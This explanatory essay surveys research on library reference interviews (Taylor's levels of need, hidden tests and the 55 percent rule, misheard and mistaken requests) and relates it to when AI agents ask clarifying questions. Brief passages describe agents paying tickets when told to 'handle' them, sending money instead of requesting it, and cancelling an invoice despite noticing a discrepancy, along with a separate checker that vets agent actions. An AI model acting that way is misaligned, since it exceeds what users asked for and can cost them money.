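# What research on library reference interviews teaches about when AI assistants should ask

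## Reference interviews and how they have been studied

A reference interview is the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a person needs, before or while searching for it. Researchers have studied these conversations since the 1960s, largely because people's first requests for help often leave out what they are after. Robert Taylor's 1968 paper on how a need turns into a question is the classic. People who build AI assistants now have a similar problem, since an assistant can misread a request and act on the misreading.

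Suppose a woman asks at a library desk where the law books are. The librarian could point to the shelves, or could ask what she hopes to find out and learn that her landlord has kept her deposit and she wants it back. Her question about law books is the stated request, and getting the deposit back is the underlying need. A leaflet from a tenants' advice service might meet that need better than the law books would. Now suppose someone gives an AI assistant access to a company's files and types "clean up the project folder". The assistant could delete old drafts, sort everything into subfolders, or rename the files consistently. The instruction doesn't specify which of these the person wants, and deleting the wrong drafts could do harm that sorting would not.

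An agent is an AI assistant that takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as answering. The folder instruction is an underspecified task, meaning that the instructions and their context do not settle which actions the person wants. The librarian and the agent have much the same options. They can answer or act at once on their best guess, or ask a clarifying question to learn more about the underlying need. They can also look further, the librarian in the catalogue and the agent in the folder, where the file dates may show which drafts are no longer in use. Looking further avoids interrupting the person, but the librarian cannot learn about the landlord from a catalogue.

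### What happens at the desk

Patrons, the people who use a library, bring their questions to the reference desk. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association (ALA), defines reference work as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need" (*Definitions of Reference*, 2021). Staff find trustworthy sources, show people how to search, suggest things to read, help with citations and software, and refer people to others who can help them better. They do this in person and by phone, text, video and online chat. In *Reference Services*, a guide to library statistics, ALA tells libraries to leave directional questions, such as where the restroom is, out of their reference totals.

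*Reference Librarianship*, a chapter in an open textbook, divides the interview into five steps. First, the patron asks a question. Second, the librarian starts a dialogue to find out what the patron really needs. Third, the librarian suggests possible sources, checks what the patron has already tried, and settles on a way to search. Fourth, they search together while the librarian explains each source. The fifth step is a follow-up.

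The profession has also written down how staff should behave during all this. RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023) are the current version of a document that first appeared in 1996. The 2023 text has six headings: inclusion, approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure. Much of it concerns manner, such as putting other work aside and not judging the topic. The parts closest to the interview ask staff to

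- let the person state the need in full,
- use both open and closed questions to identify it,
- restate the question and ask whether they have understood it,
- find out which searches the person has already tried,
- work within the time the person has,
- confirm at the end that they have met the need.

RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, approved in September 2025, repeats the core of this and also lists chatbots and AI tools among the ways a library might deliver reference service.

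According to the history in RUSA's 2022 draft revision of the guidelines, the committee that began work on them in 1992 wanted to identify observable behaviour associated with patrons' good opinion of the service. This is a different goal from giving correct answers, and research on reference work has been split between the two ever since.

### Hidden tests and the 55 percent rule

The best-known numbers about reference work come from unobtrusive tests. A researcher prepares questions with known answers, sends people called proxies to ask them at the desk as though the questions were their own, and scores the replies. The staff do not know they are being tested.

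Elzy, Nourie and colleagues, in *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, describe a careful example from Illinois State University in April 1989. They began with hundreds of questions, threw out any that the library's own collection could not answer, and kept 58. They paid 20 undergraduates $75 each to put these to 19 librarians, ten questions per librarian, which made 190 encounters. Each student looked for a particular librarian by nameplate, asked the question, and then filled in a form about the answer, the source, the minutes spent and the librarian's manner. The researchers scored the answers from 15 (complete and correct) down to 0 (wrong). How well the library did depends on where one draws the line:

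| What counts as success | Encounters (of 190) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The librarian gave a complete and correct answer | 58 | 31% |
| The same, or led or pointed the student to a source or person that had it | 111 | 58% |
| The same, or made a sensible referral to the catalogue or another floor | 121 | 64% |
| The same, or gave part of the answer | 128 | 67% |

Many academic librarians think their job is to teach students how to find things, and 58 percent is the fairer figure by that standard. A student in a hurry might prefer the figure in the first row.

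The case for testing librarians secretly is that people try harder when they know they are being watched. Weech and Goldhor (1982), in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*, compared open and hidden testing. Librarians answered fewer questions correctly when they did not know about the test, and the difference was statistically significant, though not large. But secret testing requires proxies to lie to staff and take up their time. *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton librarian's blog, argues that no research article justifies this when other methods exist. Few libraries run such tests themselves. Of the 70 research libraries that answered the question in *SPEC Kit 303*, a survey of how members of the Association of Research Libraries assess their services, 5 were using "secret shopper" studies and 62 never had.

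Peter Hernon and Charles McClure gave the method its most famous result in 1986. According to Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006), the pair wrote quick questions about facts and publications and had proxies ask them in public and academic libraries. An answer counted as accurate only if it was complete and correct and the librarian had not referred the proxy to someone else. Librarians answered accurately 55 percent of the time. This result became known as the "55 percent rule", which Jardine called something of a cliché in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995).

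The test questions behind the rule were not much like the questions patrons bring, which is one reason the rule doesn't support the common claim that librarians get nearly half of all reference questions wrong. Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989) reported on a sample of real exchanges at five academic libraries in Northern California. Only 11 percent of the questions were requests for a specific fact, and another 18 percent concerned a particular publication. The other 71 percent were requests for material on a subject or for help in using the library's sources. Hernon and McClure had thought their test questions were easier than average, but the librarians in Whitlatch's study rated factual questions as less familiar than other kinds. Patrons reported finding everything they needed more often with factual questions (79 percent,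 against 63 percent for subject questions), but finding at least something more often with subject questions (96 percent, against 89 percent).

Andrew Hubbertz made a deeper criticism in 2005, about how researchers build the tests. *Alternatives to Deception* summarises his argument that researchers tend to drop questions that nearly every librarian can answer, or almost none can, because neither kind separates good service from bad. This leaves questions of middling difficulty, which produce middling scores.

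A desk's overall success rate depends on its mix of questions. Suppose librarians correctly answer 95 percent of easy questions, 55 percent of middling ones and 10 percent of hard ones. At a desk where 60 percent of the questions are easy, 30 percent middling and 10 percent hard, the overall rate would be 0.60 × 95 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.10 × 10, or 74.5 percent. If the shares of easy and hard questions were swapped, the rate would drop to 32 percent. A researcher who excluded the easy and hard questions would report 55 percent at both desks.

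Hubbertz still thought questions of medium difficulty were useful for comparing libraries, or two ways of running the same library, provided everyone gets the same test. Many published studies had not met that condition, and Hubbertz called their results "for practical purposes, nearly worthless".

Tidy test questions also make it hard to study the interview itself, because they leave little to clarify. Elzy and colleagues had to help each student invent a cover story in case the librarian started a longer conversation. Students with assigned questions have no real need for the information, so a librarian who asks what it is for can learn nothing true. The Library Visit Study, a long-running Canadian project, avoided this problem by sending students in with their own questions.

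### Transcripts

Chat services keep a written record of what both sides typed, so researchers can study real questions without sending anyone in disguise. Researchers usually code the transcripts by assigning each relevant remark to a category, then count the remarks in each. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) has categories for clarifying questions about the topic, the background, the searches already made, how much the person wants and in what type of source. It has separate codes for verification, corrections, follow-up questions and referrals. This coding captures far more about the conversation than a hidden test usually does, and another coder can check it against the transcript.

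Researchers can also use transcripts to score accuracy. Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske examined 419 questions in 351 chat transcripts from the University of Maryland and judged that librarians had answered 92 percent correctly. *Alternatives to Deception* compares this with the 55 percent rule and suggests that Hubbertz's argument makes the gap less puzzling. The mix of questions may also help explain the gap, since about 41 percent were about the library's policies and procedures, which its staff ought to know, and only 14 percent were the quick factual questions that dominate hidden tests.

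A transcript shows only what people said. If a patron types "thanks" and logs off, the coder cannot tell whether she got what she came for or gave up politely, and if she needed something other than what she asked for, the transcript may not show it. Conversations at a physical desk leave no transcript unless somebody records them. Kwon and Gregory, in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction in Chat Reference*, made up for some of what transcripts leave out by matching 422 chat transcripts with surveys that the same users filled in, so that they could compare what the librarian did with what the user thought of it.

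### Satisfaction and willingness to return

Exit surveys collect answers from patrons, the only people with direct knowledge of what they needed. *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success*, by Bunge, describes what is probably the most thorough version. The librarian and patron each fill in half of a paired form about the same question, and a computer matches the halves. Bunge counted a success only when the patron reported finding just what was wanted and being completely satisfied with it. By that strict measure, the success rate was 60 percent across 42 public libraries and 56 percent across 48 academic ones. Including patrons who found approximately what they wanted raised the rates to 71 and 68 percent. The strict rates are close to the 55 percent rule, but they don't confirm it because they measure something different.

 

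Both halves of the form are biased toward reporting success. Patrons are grateful for attention and often don't know what a better answer would have looked like. Librarians find it hard to record a failure after doing their best, and one who misunderstood the patron's need may sincerely believe the answer met it. Part of Bunge's remedy is to offer "partially" as well as yes and no, because both groups then admit to more shortfalls.

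Different methods can produce very different results. Dilevko (2000), in *My mother can't quite understand why I decided to go to library school*, compares studies of questions about government documents. A hidden test across Canada, with 488 questions at 104 libraries, produced complete answers 29 percent of the time, or 42 percent with partial answers included. A study that used paired forms like Bunge's at one North Carolina library reported 72 percent. Dilevko suspects that patrons gave kind ratings because they felt the staff expected them. That may well be so, but the second study covered only one library and involved different questions, so the method cannot explain the whole gap.

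In 1989, Joan Durrance proposed a different measure, which was whether the person would return to the same librarian. Graduate students posed as patrons in various libraries and then answered a questionnaire. Between 60 and 64 percent said they would probably return. The measure is appealing because it covers the whole encounter, including whether the librarian seemed interested, and because a patron who is willing to come back gives the library another chance to meet a need it missed.

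Jardine asked real patrons the same question at the University at Albany in 1993, and 99 out of 100 said yes. The staff knew about the survey, though their department head doubted that it would change their behavior. A student handed out the forms from behind the reference desk and missed patrons who left the floor too quickly. Any of this could have raised the figure, and Durrance's library students may have been harder to please. Jardine's more useful result is that the measures were only loosely related. About a quarter of the patrons who got a satisfactory answer were less than "very satisfied" with the librarian. Of the six who did not report a satisfactory answer, five still gave the librarian the top rating, and some explained that the information wasn't available. A patron who believed a wrong answer could have given the same responses as one who got a correct answer.

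## Why the first request often differs from the need

Most explanations of why a stated request can mislead go back to Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped open-ended interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians, who work for companies, laboratories and government agencies rather than for the general public. He wanted to know what librarians try to learn from a person with a question, how the organisation of their files affects the conversation, and what kinds of answer people will accept.

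Taylor chose special librarians because their patrons bring substantial questions, care about the result and know what an acceptable answer looks like. These librarians also have to find the material themselves, so they have to understand the question. Public and academic librarians often have a duty to teach and too few staff for long conversations. In the longer report behind the article, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), Taylor thanks ten people, presumably those on the tapes, at eight organisations, including Bell Laboratories, the RAND Corporation and the Federal Aviation Agency.

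### Four levels of need

Taylor described four levels at which a person can have a need for information. The woman who asked for the law books because her landlord had kept her deposit could have gone through all of them:

| Level | What it is | The tenant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A real need that the person can't yet put into words, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Something about the way she left the flat still bothers her |
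| Conscious need | A description, in the person's own mind, of an ill-defined area of doubt, which would ramble if spoken aloud | He says it's for the carpet, but the carpet was old, and is he even allowed to do that? |
| Formalized need | A clear and reasoned statement of the question | How can I get back a deposit that my landlord kept because of ordinary wear? |
| Compromised need | The question as the person puts it to the library, recast to suit what they think it can deliver | Where are the law books? |

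Taylor offered the levels only as convenient points on a continuum. In his account, a skilled librarian works back with the patron from the compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes as far as the conscious one, before turning the need into a search.

Working back from the request to the need matters because every search involves some compromise. A catalogue has no entry for the tenant's carpet, so somebody has to translate her problem into the terms the library files things under. She did this herself and came up with "law books". A librarian who knew about the deposit might try "small claims" or "tenancy agreements", or skip the catalogue and phone an advice service.

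### Why people recast their needs

Taylor's main explanation is that people ask for what they think the library can supply. They know it has books, reports and tables, so they ask for one of those. One librarian told him, "For most people, I am the information system," and people don't usually explain their problems to a system. They explain more to someone they accept as a colleague. In Taylor's special libraries, whether people accepted a librarian this way seemed to depend on whether the librarian knew the subject.

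Past experience plays a part too. Another librarian said that school, public and college libraries had taught people to see a library as "a place you almost have to drag something out of". Patrons also tended to ask very specific questions, and Taylor suspected they were embarrassed to show how much they didn't know.

For *User revealment* (1999), Ragnar Nordlie recorded 170 conversations between patrons and librarians at a Norwegian public library and transcribed 50 of them. One man asked for a book on dragon ships and stave churches, but he wanted pictures of the carved figures on the front of such ships for a dragon-boat festival. A woman asked for material on events in 1895, and the librarian began looking for general histories of the nineteenth century. The librarian then learned that the woman's family was celebrating a great-grandmother's hundredth birthday and that she needed short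 items to liven up a speech. She left with photocopies of the local newspaper from 1895.

Neither seems to have been confused about what they wanted, and both explained it with little prompting. Nordlie attributes broad openings like these to people's beliefs about the system and to the customs of conversation, rather than to an inability to express the need. People don't normally begin with their family affairs when talking to a stranger. A vague opening can also work like a greeting, establishing contact and some common ground before the details come out.

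Shyness can't be the whole explanation, though, because people are just as vague with machines. Nordlie also studied logs from a catalogue terminal at the Oslo public library. One person typed "Britain", got 545 references, and only then tried "Witan", a council of nobles in England before the Norman conquest. The catalogue had nothing under that word. Subject headings describe whole books, so a person with a narrow question may sensibly start with a broad term. This fits Taylor's main explanation well.

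Nordlie didn't interview anyone afterwards, so he had to infer from the recordings and logs what people wanted. He also transcribed only conversations with some discussion between the opening request and the final choice of material, so a patron who asked plainly for something and got it would not be among the 50.

### Five filters

Taylor identified from the interviews five kinds of information that librarians try to collect, which he called filters. They come up in roughly the order below, although a single remark from the patron may supply several at once.

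The first thing to establish is the subject, including its limits and structure. One librarian remembered a patron who was interested in "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether these were the spring terminals used in jacks and plugs. They weren't, and the patron said something about binding posts. The librarian then asked about soldered terminals, and the patron said they were the wrapped type. Each wrong guess drew out another detail, and the librarian credited practical experience in radio engineering for being able to picture the parts. The librarian reconstructed the conversation from memory, with a "probably" in nearly every line, so it is an example of how such a conversation can go, not an exact record.

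Taylor thought the patron's motivation was probably the most critical thing to learn. People who can't define what they want can often say why they want it, and the reason may change the subject. One patron asked a librarian to check whether a place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Taylor doesn't say how the conversation got there. But a librarian who had only confirmed that the place existed would have answered correctly and scored a complete success on a hidden test. Another patron wanted a copy of *Aviation Week*, and the librarian ended up helping with a company's proposal on commercial aviation.

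These requests were narrower than the needs behind them, whereas the Norwegian patrons started out too broad. Nordlie found that in Norway, too, most changes in the direction of a search came from knowing the patron's purpose. Patrons mostly volunteered this information, and only 6 percent of the librarians' questions were about purpose or motivation.

Personal background covers what the patron already knows, where they stand in the organisation, and whether they have used the library before. It affects how technical the answer should be and which questions the librarian can politely ask. One librarian described people who came to the library as a last resort and felt that someone was looking over their shoulder. The librarian already knows most of a regular patron's background. Sometimes the patron is only a messenger for someone more senior and can't explain the need at all.

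The next filter is the fit between the request and the library's files. The librarian restates the need in terms that match how the library has arranged its material. One librarian compared the interview to a game of chess in which only the librarian knows the rules. Taylor counted the catalogue and indexes as files, along with past requests, notes in a desk drawer, and the librarian's memory of who knows what. Patrons can help with this part too. One librarian routinely asked them where they thought the best place to look would be. A patron vaguely recalled something in an engineering society's proceedings from about 1963, and that gave the librarian enough to start the search.

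Finally, the librarian needs to know what kind of answer the patron will accept. A 30-minute deadline determines what form the answer can take and limits how many questions the librarian can ask. A specialist asking about their own field may want a thorough search. If they ask about a neighbouring field, someone has probably requested their opinion on it, and one good review article may be enough. Patrons often change their minds about what they will accept during the conversation, as they learn what the library has.

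### Commands and questions

Taylor used the difference between a command and a question to explain why library systems frustrated people. A command is a request for a specific item, or for material on a specific combination of subjects, that the person has already assumed will meet their need. The library supplies it, and the process ends. The person is satisfied "by definition", as Taylor put it, because the system cannot detect that they asked for the wrong thing. A question describes an area of doubt. The person may change the question as they learn more, and the librarian can negotiate its meaning with them.

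A command assumes that the person knows exactly what they want and can describe it, for instance by author and title, or that they know how the system works, which Taylor called "the rules of the game", or both. He thought the first assumption might sometimes be true but the second was false, with some exceptions.

His evidence included accounts that about 20 undergraduates wrote of their own searches for information. None of them thought about the library's collection as a whole and planned how to approach it. One wanted to know how a particular amplifier worked in a particular computer memory unit. When the student could find no more specific data, they changed the question to how amplifiers of that general type are analysed. Someone who treated the original wording as a command would have stopped there and recorded a failed search.

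People still use both models. *The Importance of Information Need*, a chapter in a book on information searching, associates commands with computer science, where people usually picture a machine that takes an input and returns an output. Information scientists are more inclined to see a gap in a person's understanding that makes it hard to write a good query. The chapter treats the computer scientists' picture as a fair description of a late stage in a task, when the person has settled on a focus.

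Instructions to an agent are usually phrased as commands, but that does not make Taylor's assumptions true. Suppose someone types "delete the old backups" to an agent that manages a company's servers. They may know exactly which backups they mean, if everyone in the office uses "old" for anything made before the move to a new server. Or they may want to free up space on a nearly full disk and have never considered which backups count as old.

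They may also be wrong about how the backups work. Many systems save a full copy once a week and, on the other days, only what has changed since the day before. Somebody who doesn't know this could tell the agent to delete Sunday's full copy and keep Tuesday's backup, which is useless on its own.

The agent can find out how the backups work by reading the system's settings, much as Taylor's librarians knew the files far better than their patrons did. But the settings are unlikely to show why the person wants the backups gone. If the disk is full, moving the files to cheaper storage would solve the problem without losing any data. The agent might learn the reason from an earlier message, but otherwise it would have to ask. If the instruction came from the administrator who set up the backups, and named a folder and a cut-off date, both of Taylor's assumptions would probably hold, and a clarifying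 question about either would add little.

### How well the account has held up

Taylor wrote that no quantitative data existed on these conversations, and in the 1967 report he added that a study like his probably could not produce any. He called his scheme a first pass that still required data and testing. Christina Pikas, in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* (2007), reviewed the article as a classic and found that it gave too little detail to judge the methods. Taylor did not explain how he chose the librarians or analysed the tapes. He also heard only from librarians, who are more likely to remember the patrons who needed something different than the many who wanted what they asked for.

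Taylor's choice of libraries also limits his findings. David Tyckoson argues in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries: A Timeless Topic in a Timeless Article* (2015) that the problems Taylor found would be worse elsewhere, because engineers, scientists and lawyers have a more precise vocabulary than most people. That is plausible for vocabulary, but Taylor deliberately chose libraries where people brought substantial questions, and a public desk also gets many simple ones.

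The article has still been very influential. In late 2014 Tyckoson counted 364 citations in Web of Science, an index of academic journals, and more than 1,000 in Google Scholar. Citations per year had risen over time, peaking in 2011. In *The influence of Taylor's paper, Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (2013), Yu-Wei Chang examined what authors had cited it for between 1969 and 2010. The four levels were cited most, at 31.7 percent, and their share was growing. Question negotiation, the subject of the interviews, came second at 20.5 percent, and its share was declining. Authors were also citing Taylor less often as evidence and more often for a term or as background.

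The four levels didn't come from the interviews. As Pikas points out, Taylor had already listed them in an earlier paper and partly credited another author. They are an idea about how needs develop, and hardly anyone tested it for decades. In *The language of information need* (2019), Ian Ruthven reviewed roughly 300 papers that had cited Taylor since 2013 and found none that offered or cited an empirical way to tell the levels apart.

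Ruthven then tried to tell conscious needs from formalized ones himself, using more than 1,100 posts from British online forums about diabetes, student finance, young motherhood and sexual health. He classed a post as a formalized need if it clearly stated what the person wanted to know, such as whether diabetic Easter eggs are bad for you. Posts that described a situation and asked vaguely for advice counted as conscious needs. A second person classified a tenth of the posts and agreed with him reasonably well. The conscious posts were at least about twice as long as the formalized ones (164 words against 70 on the diabetes forum) and used more words for negative emotions in all four groups.

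So readers can distinguish two of Taylor's levels in what people write. The study doesn't show that anyone moves from one level to the next, and it leaves out the compromised need, the one that misleads librarians. Ruthven thought compromised needs didn't arise on the forums because people weren't wording their requests for a particular information system. If he's right, the forums offer some indirect support for Taylor, since people writing to other people gave long accounts of their situations, sometimes apologizing for the length, while the patrons in Norway typically opened with a single sentence.

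The evidence that compromised needs are common is weaker than librarians tend to assume. Taylor called it an "obvious truism" that people seldom ask at first for what they want. In *Compromised need and the label effect* (2009), Jeppe Nicolaisen reviewed the evidence for such claims and found technical problems in the studies said to confirm them. In some large studies, few questions changed during the interview, which could mean that people often ask for exactly what they want. But the librarians in those studies had not interviewed anyone in depth, so they could have missed the underlying need. Nicolaisen concluded that the evidence does not settle the matter.

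One of Taylor's librarians recommended an "eternal suspicion" that patrons want something other than what they ask for. Nothing at the desk can disprove this suspicion, because even if a patron insists that she wants the book she named, the librarian can always decide that she really needs something else. The attitude can also become condescending. Another librarian told Taylor that "my function is to help him decide what it is he wants". A patron who is unsure may welcome that help, but it may insult someone who already knows what he wants. The patron with the binding posts did know, and the librarian needed help to understand his request.

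Some requests need no interview. Neal Kaske argued in 2004 that questions about when the library is open, whether it provides a certain service, or how to get into its databases from off campus need no negotiation. Radford and Connaway quote this in their scheme for coding chat transcripts, which has a category for questions that need no clarification. Their example is a person who couldn't find the Writ of Execution form online with the other forms. The librarian replied with the form's number and a link.

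Kaske's evidence is that these people hang up or log off as soon as they have the answer, sometimes without a thank-you. This isn't very convincing, because people who got a useless answer might leave just as quickly. A better argument is that the answer would be the same whatever the reason for asking. A patron may ask about the closing time because she has a book to return or is meeting a friend there, and "eight o'clock" works in both cases. The court form is slightly riskier, because someone unfamiliar with the courts could ask for the wrong form by its correct name.

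## Kinds of unclear request

A person who asks for the wrong court form by its correct name has made a mistake, while the tenant who asked for the law books simply asked for something broader than she needed. A librarian would have to ask a question to help either of them, but a question that gets the tenant to explain about her deposit might not reveal that the other person has asked for the wrong form.

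A request can be unclear in at least four ways. It can contain words with several meanings. It can be an indirect request, which asks for a broad subject or a type of source when the person needs something specific. It can rest on a mistake, such as a misremembered title. It can also be an imposed query, which one person frames and another asks for them. A request may have several of these problems at once.

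### Words with several meanings

Dewdney and Michell (1996), in *Oranges and peaches*, studied what they called communication accidents, in which the librarian or the patron gets a key word wrong. They had several hundred records of reference interviews that had gone badly, and most of their examples were conversations that librarians later recalled at a workshop or in an interview. They wanted to find as many types of accident as possible and did not count how often each type occurs.

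Some of these accidents come from words that sound the same, such as "whales" and "Wales". Others come from one word with two senses. A patron who wanted to "cure a fish" had a sick pet, but the librarian thought of smoked fish. Another patron, an elderly woman who had trouble walking, asked for the globe. The librarian assumed she meant the newspaper of that name and sent her to another floor, but she wanted a globe of the world.

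When two words sound alike, the context usually shows which one a patron means. A librarian won't mistake a question about the life cycle of whales for one about Wales. But patrons tend to start with something like "do you have a book on" and name only a subject, and the librarian then picks whichever meaning comes to mind first. One librarian who had been working on a proposal for a UNIX computer system thought a patron asking about eunuchs meant UNIX, until the patron mentioned Greece and Rome.

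Repeating the request back to the patron catches some of these errors. If the librarian says "house plans", a patron who wants house plants will object. Repetition can't catch "whales" misheard as "Wales", though, because the librarian's version will sound right to the patron. Dewdney and Michell recommend also asking a question about the subject as the librarian understands it. "What kind of statistics about Wales would you like?" will probably lead the patron to mention the animals, even if the librarian never suspected a misunderstanding.

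Agents mostly read typed instructions, so they have more trouble with words with two meanings than with words that sound alike. Suppose a user tells an agent that manages a committee's agenda to "table the budget item". In Britain this usually means bringing it up for discussion, and in the United States it means putting it off. The agent could ask, "Should the committee discuss the budget on Thursday or leave it for later?"

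*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which also depends on the context. For example, "table the budget" is ambiguous because "table" can mean either add to the agenda or postpone. If the budget is already on Thursday's agenda, though, the user can hardly be asking the agent to add it, so the instruction is not underspecified and the agent might not need to ask. An instruction can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets. "Handle" has a familiar meaning, but it leaves open whether the user wants the agent to pay the tickets, reject them or just report them.

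Agents sometimes act wrongly even when the request is clear. She and her colleagues also describe a user who tells an agent to request $30 from someone named Daniel, and an agent that sends Daniel $30 instead. The user was clear, and so, presumably, was the patron who asked for house plants. An agent that has misread a clear instruction has little reason to ask about it. Their remedy is a separate program that checks each action against the user's words before the agent carries it out.

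### Indirect requests

*The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (Halldorsson and Murfin, 1977) describes two forms of indirect request. In one, the patron asks for books on a broad subject, such as philosophy, but wants a particular quotation from Aristotle. In the other, the patron asks for a type of source they assume will contain the answer, such as an index to philosophy when they want to know how styles of living relate to architecture. The librarians in the study often uncovered such needs with a question like "What type of thing do you want to look up?"

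Requests for the wrong type of source are harder to recognize because the patron sounds competent. Someone who asks for an index seems to have a plan, unlike a patron who asks where the literature books are and plainly doesn't know the library well. But in an earlier study by Murfin, 64 percent of the sources that patrons chose were arguably inappropriate.

A user who wants to know how many customers renewed in March might tell an agent to "export the full customer list to a spreadsheet." The agent could count the renewals in the database and report the number. If it exports the list instead, the user still has to count the renewals, and there is an extra file containing customers' addresses and phone numbers. Asking "What do you need to find out from the list?" would probably reveal what the user needs.

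Halldorsson and Murfin estimated that 20 to 25 percent of questions in academic libraries do not represent what the patron needs. The higher figure comes from Murfin's 1970 master's thesis, and the lower one from Cole's *Some Characteristics of Reference Work* (1946). For Cole's study, thirteen libraries recorded questions in April 1941, noting what each patron asked for and what the exact question was. In the academic libraries, 45 readers, or nearly 21 percent, had not asked specifically for what they needed. Most often, students asked for a large subject when they wanted one aspect of it. Others named the wrong publication. One student asked for "reports of the Bureau of Standards" but needed material on analysing samples of part-wool cloth, which the library found with the help of *Chemical Abstracts*.

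These estimates shouldn't be applied to other kinds of library. In the same study, nearly 11 percent of readers in special libraries had this difficulty, but only 5 of 467 (about 1 percent) did in public libraries. People may have asked more clearly in the public libraries, or the librarians there may have interviewed less and missed hidden needs, the problem Nicolaisen raised about such counts. The librarians were also too busy to record every question, and they may have skipped some types more than others.

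Dewdney and Michell mention a much higher figure, from studies suggesting that about half of patrons' opening questions require an interview. This category is broader because a librarian may need to ask about a date or reading level even when the patron has asked for the right thing.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

The title of *Oranges and peaches* comes from a story that circulated among librarians online. A student asked for a book called *Oranges and Peaches*, which the librarian couldn't find in the catalogue. The student knew only that the author was "Charles somebody", and he grew angry because his professor had promised that the library would have hundreds of copies. When he said the professor had called it the Bible of evolution, the librarian realised that he wanted *On the Origin of Species*. Dewdney and Michell edited the story for length and had seen several variants, so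 the details may not be reliable.

They call this a secondhand accident. The student had misheard the title in class and repeated what he'd heard accurately, so the librarian heard him correctly and still had the wrong book. In a related accident, the patron remembers the meaning of a title but not the words. One patron who wanted Stephen King's novel *Pet Sematary* asked for "Animal Graveyard". Someone who has read a few of King's books might guess the title, but a word-for-word title search would find nothing.

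A patron with an indirect request can say what they need when a librarian asks, but a mistaken patron will confirm the mistake. If the librarian had asked, "You want *Oranges and Peaches*?", the student would have said yes. It is more useful to ask where the patron heard of the thing. When a patron wanted information on "Dart's Child", a library technician asked what that was, and the patron replied that anyone who knew wouldn't be asking. The technician then asked where the phrase came from, and the patron said an anthropology lecture. With that clue, the technician found Dart's Child, a fossil better known as the Taung baby, in a social sciences encyclopedia under the name of the scientist Raymond Dart.

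Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel the duplicate invoice" from a plumber. The plumber has sent two invoices for the same amount, one for work in May and the other for work in June. Asking "Do you want me to cancel the duplicate?" would only get a yes. The agent can do better than the librarian in the story because it can open both invoices and ask, "These are for different months. Is one of them still a duplicate?"

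### Planted questions at two libraries

Halldorsson and Murfin tested how well library staff dealt with indirect and mistaken requests. They prepared 25 pairs of questions from Murfin's experience of reference work. Each pair began with an indirect request and continued with one that contained an error, such as "Massaponti" for the writer Maupassant, or Shelley's poem "Agnes Eve" for Keats's "The Eve of St. Agnes." Seven investigators posed as patrons and put each pair to a staff member at each of two midwestern university libraries. Professional librarians staffed the desk at one, while nonprofessionals who could call on subject specialists answered the questions at the other.

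The investigators made the indirect requests fairly easy to recognize by acting a little confused and making remarks like "I'm new here". To succeed, the staff member only had to ask within five minutes for more specific information about what the patron wanted, and didn't have to find the right material. With the mistaken requests, the staff member had no time limit, but had to detect the error and either correct it or show the patron where to find the correct information. If the staff member tried to end the conversation in the first 15 minutes, the investigator lingered near the desk or asked something else.

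| Type of request | Number put to each library | Professionals succeeded | Nonprofessionals succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 11 | 10 (91%) | 8 (73%) |
| Wrong type of source | 10 | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Misspelling | 12 | 9 (75%) | 3 (25%) |
| General error | 13 | 5 (38%) | 2 (16%) |

The article has some slips in its numbers. It tabulates only 21 indirect requests, although there were 25 pairs, and it gives 2 out of 13 as 16 percent instead of 15. It also reports that the professionals corrected 67 percent of the errors once referrals and consultations are counted, but the count beside this is 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. The nonprofessionals corrected 7 out of 25, or 28 percent, so the overall gap was 32 points, not the 39 that the article gives.

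Professionals did better on every type of request, but the study can't show that their training was the reason. It included only one library of each kind, so other differences between the two, such as how busy the desks were, could have contributed. The nonprofessionals also seemed to see their job as teaching people to use the library. When a patron asked for an almanac of literature, they tended to walk the patron to the catalogue and look under that heading. Individuals also varied a good deal, and one nonprofessional did as well as any professional. There were so few questions of each type that a single answer changes a percentage by about 8 to 10 points.

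About half of the nonprofessionals' failures happened because they never questioned what the patron had told them, compared with only 15 percent of the professionals' failures. The professionals often sensed that something was wrong but did little about it. Halldorsson and Murfin report that professionals recognized an error and made no attempt to correct it on 35 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent for nonprofessionals.

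The professionals avoided difficult interviews. They tried to correct 83 percent of the misspellings, which they could check in a reference book. Correcting a general error mainly required talking to the patron, but they asked "only a few perfunctory questions" and ignored the investigators' clues. Nobody in either group corrected a general error without already knowing something about the subject.

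Professionals often worked alone and were short of time, but in some cases they avoided the interview even when no other patrons were in sight. Halldorsson and Murfin suspected that professionals had fallen into the habit of pursuing a question only as far as a reference book could help. Staff may also have worried that patrons would resent more questions, or expected to learn nothing from the answers. These motives are guesses based on records of what people said at the desk.

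Staff can therefore notice a problem without asking about it. An agent could fail in the same way by finding two invoices with different dates, mentioning the difference in its notes, and canceling one of them without asking.

### Imposed queries

Many people who come to a library are asking on behalf of someone else, and their questions are called imposed queries. *Imposed information seeking in public libraries and school library media centres* (Gross, 2001) reports on a questionnaire completed by 1,107 adults who had asked a reference question in 13 Californian public libraries, about 65 percent of those invited. A quarter of them said they were looking for information for another person. Their own children were the largest group they asked for, at 35 percent of these requests. Spouses and instructors each accounted for 16 percent and employers for 12 percent.

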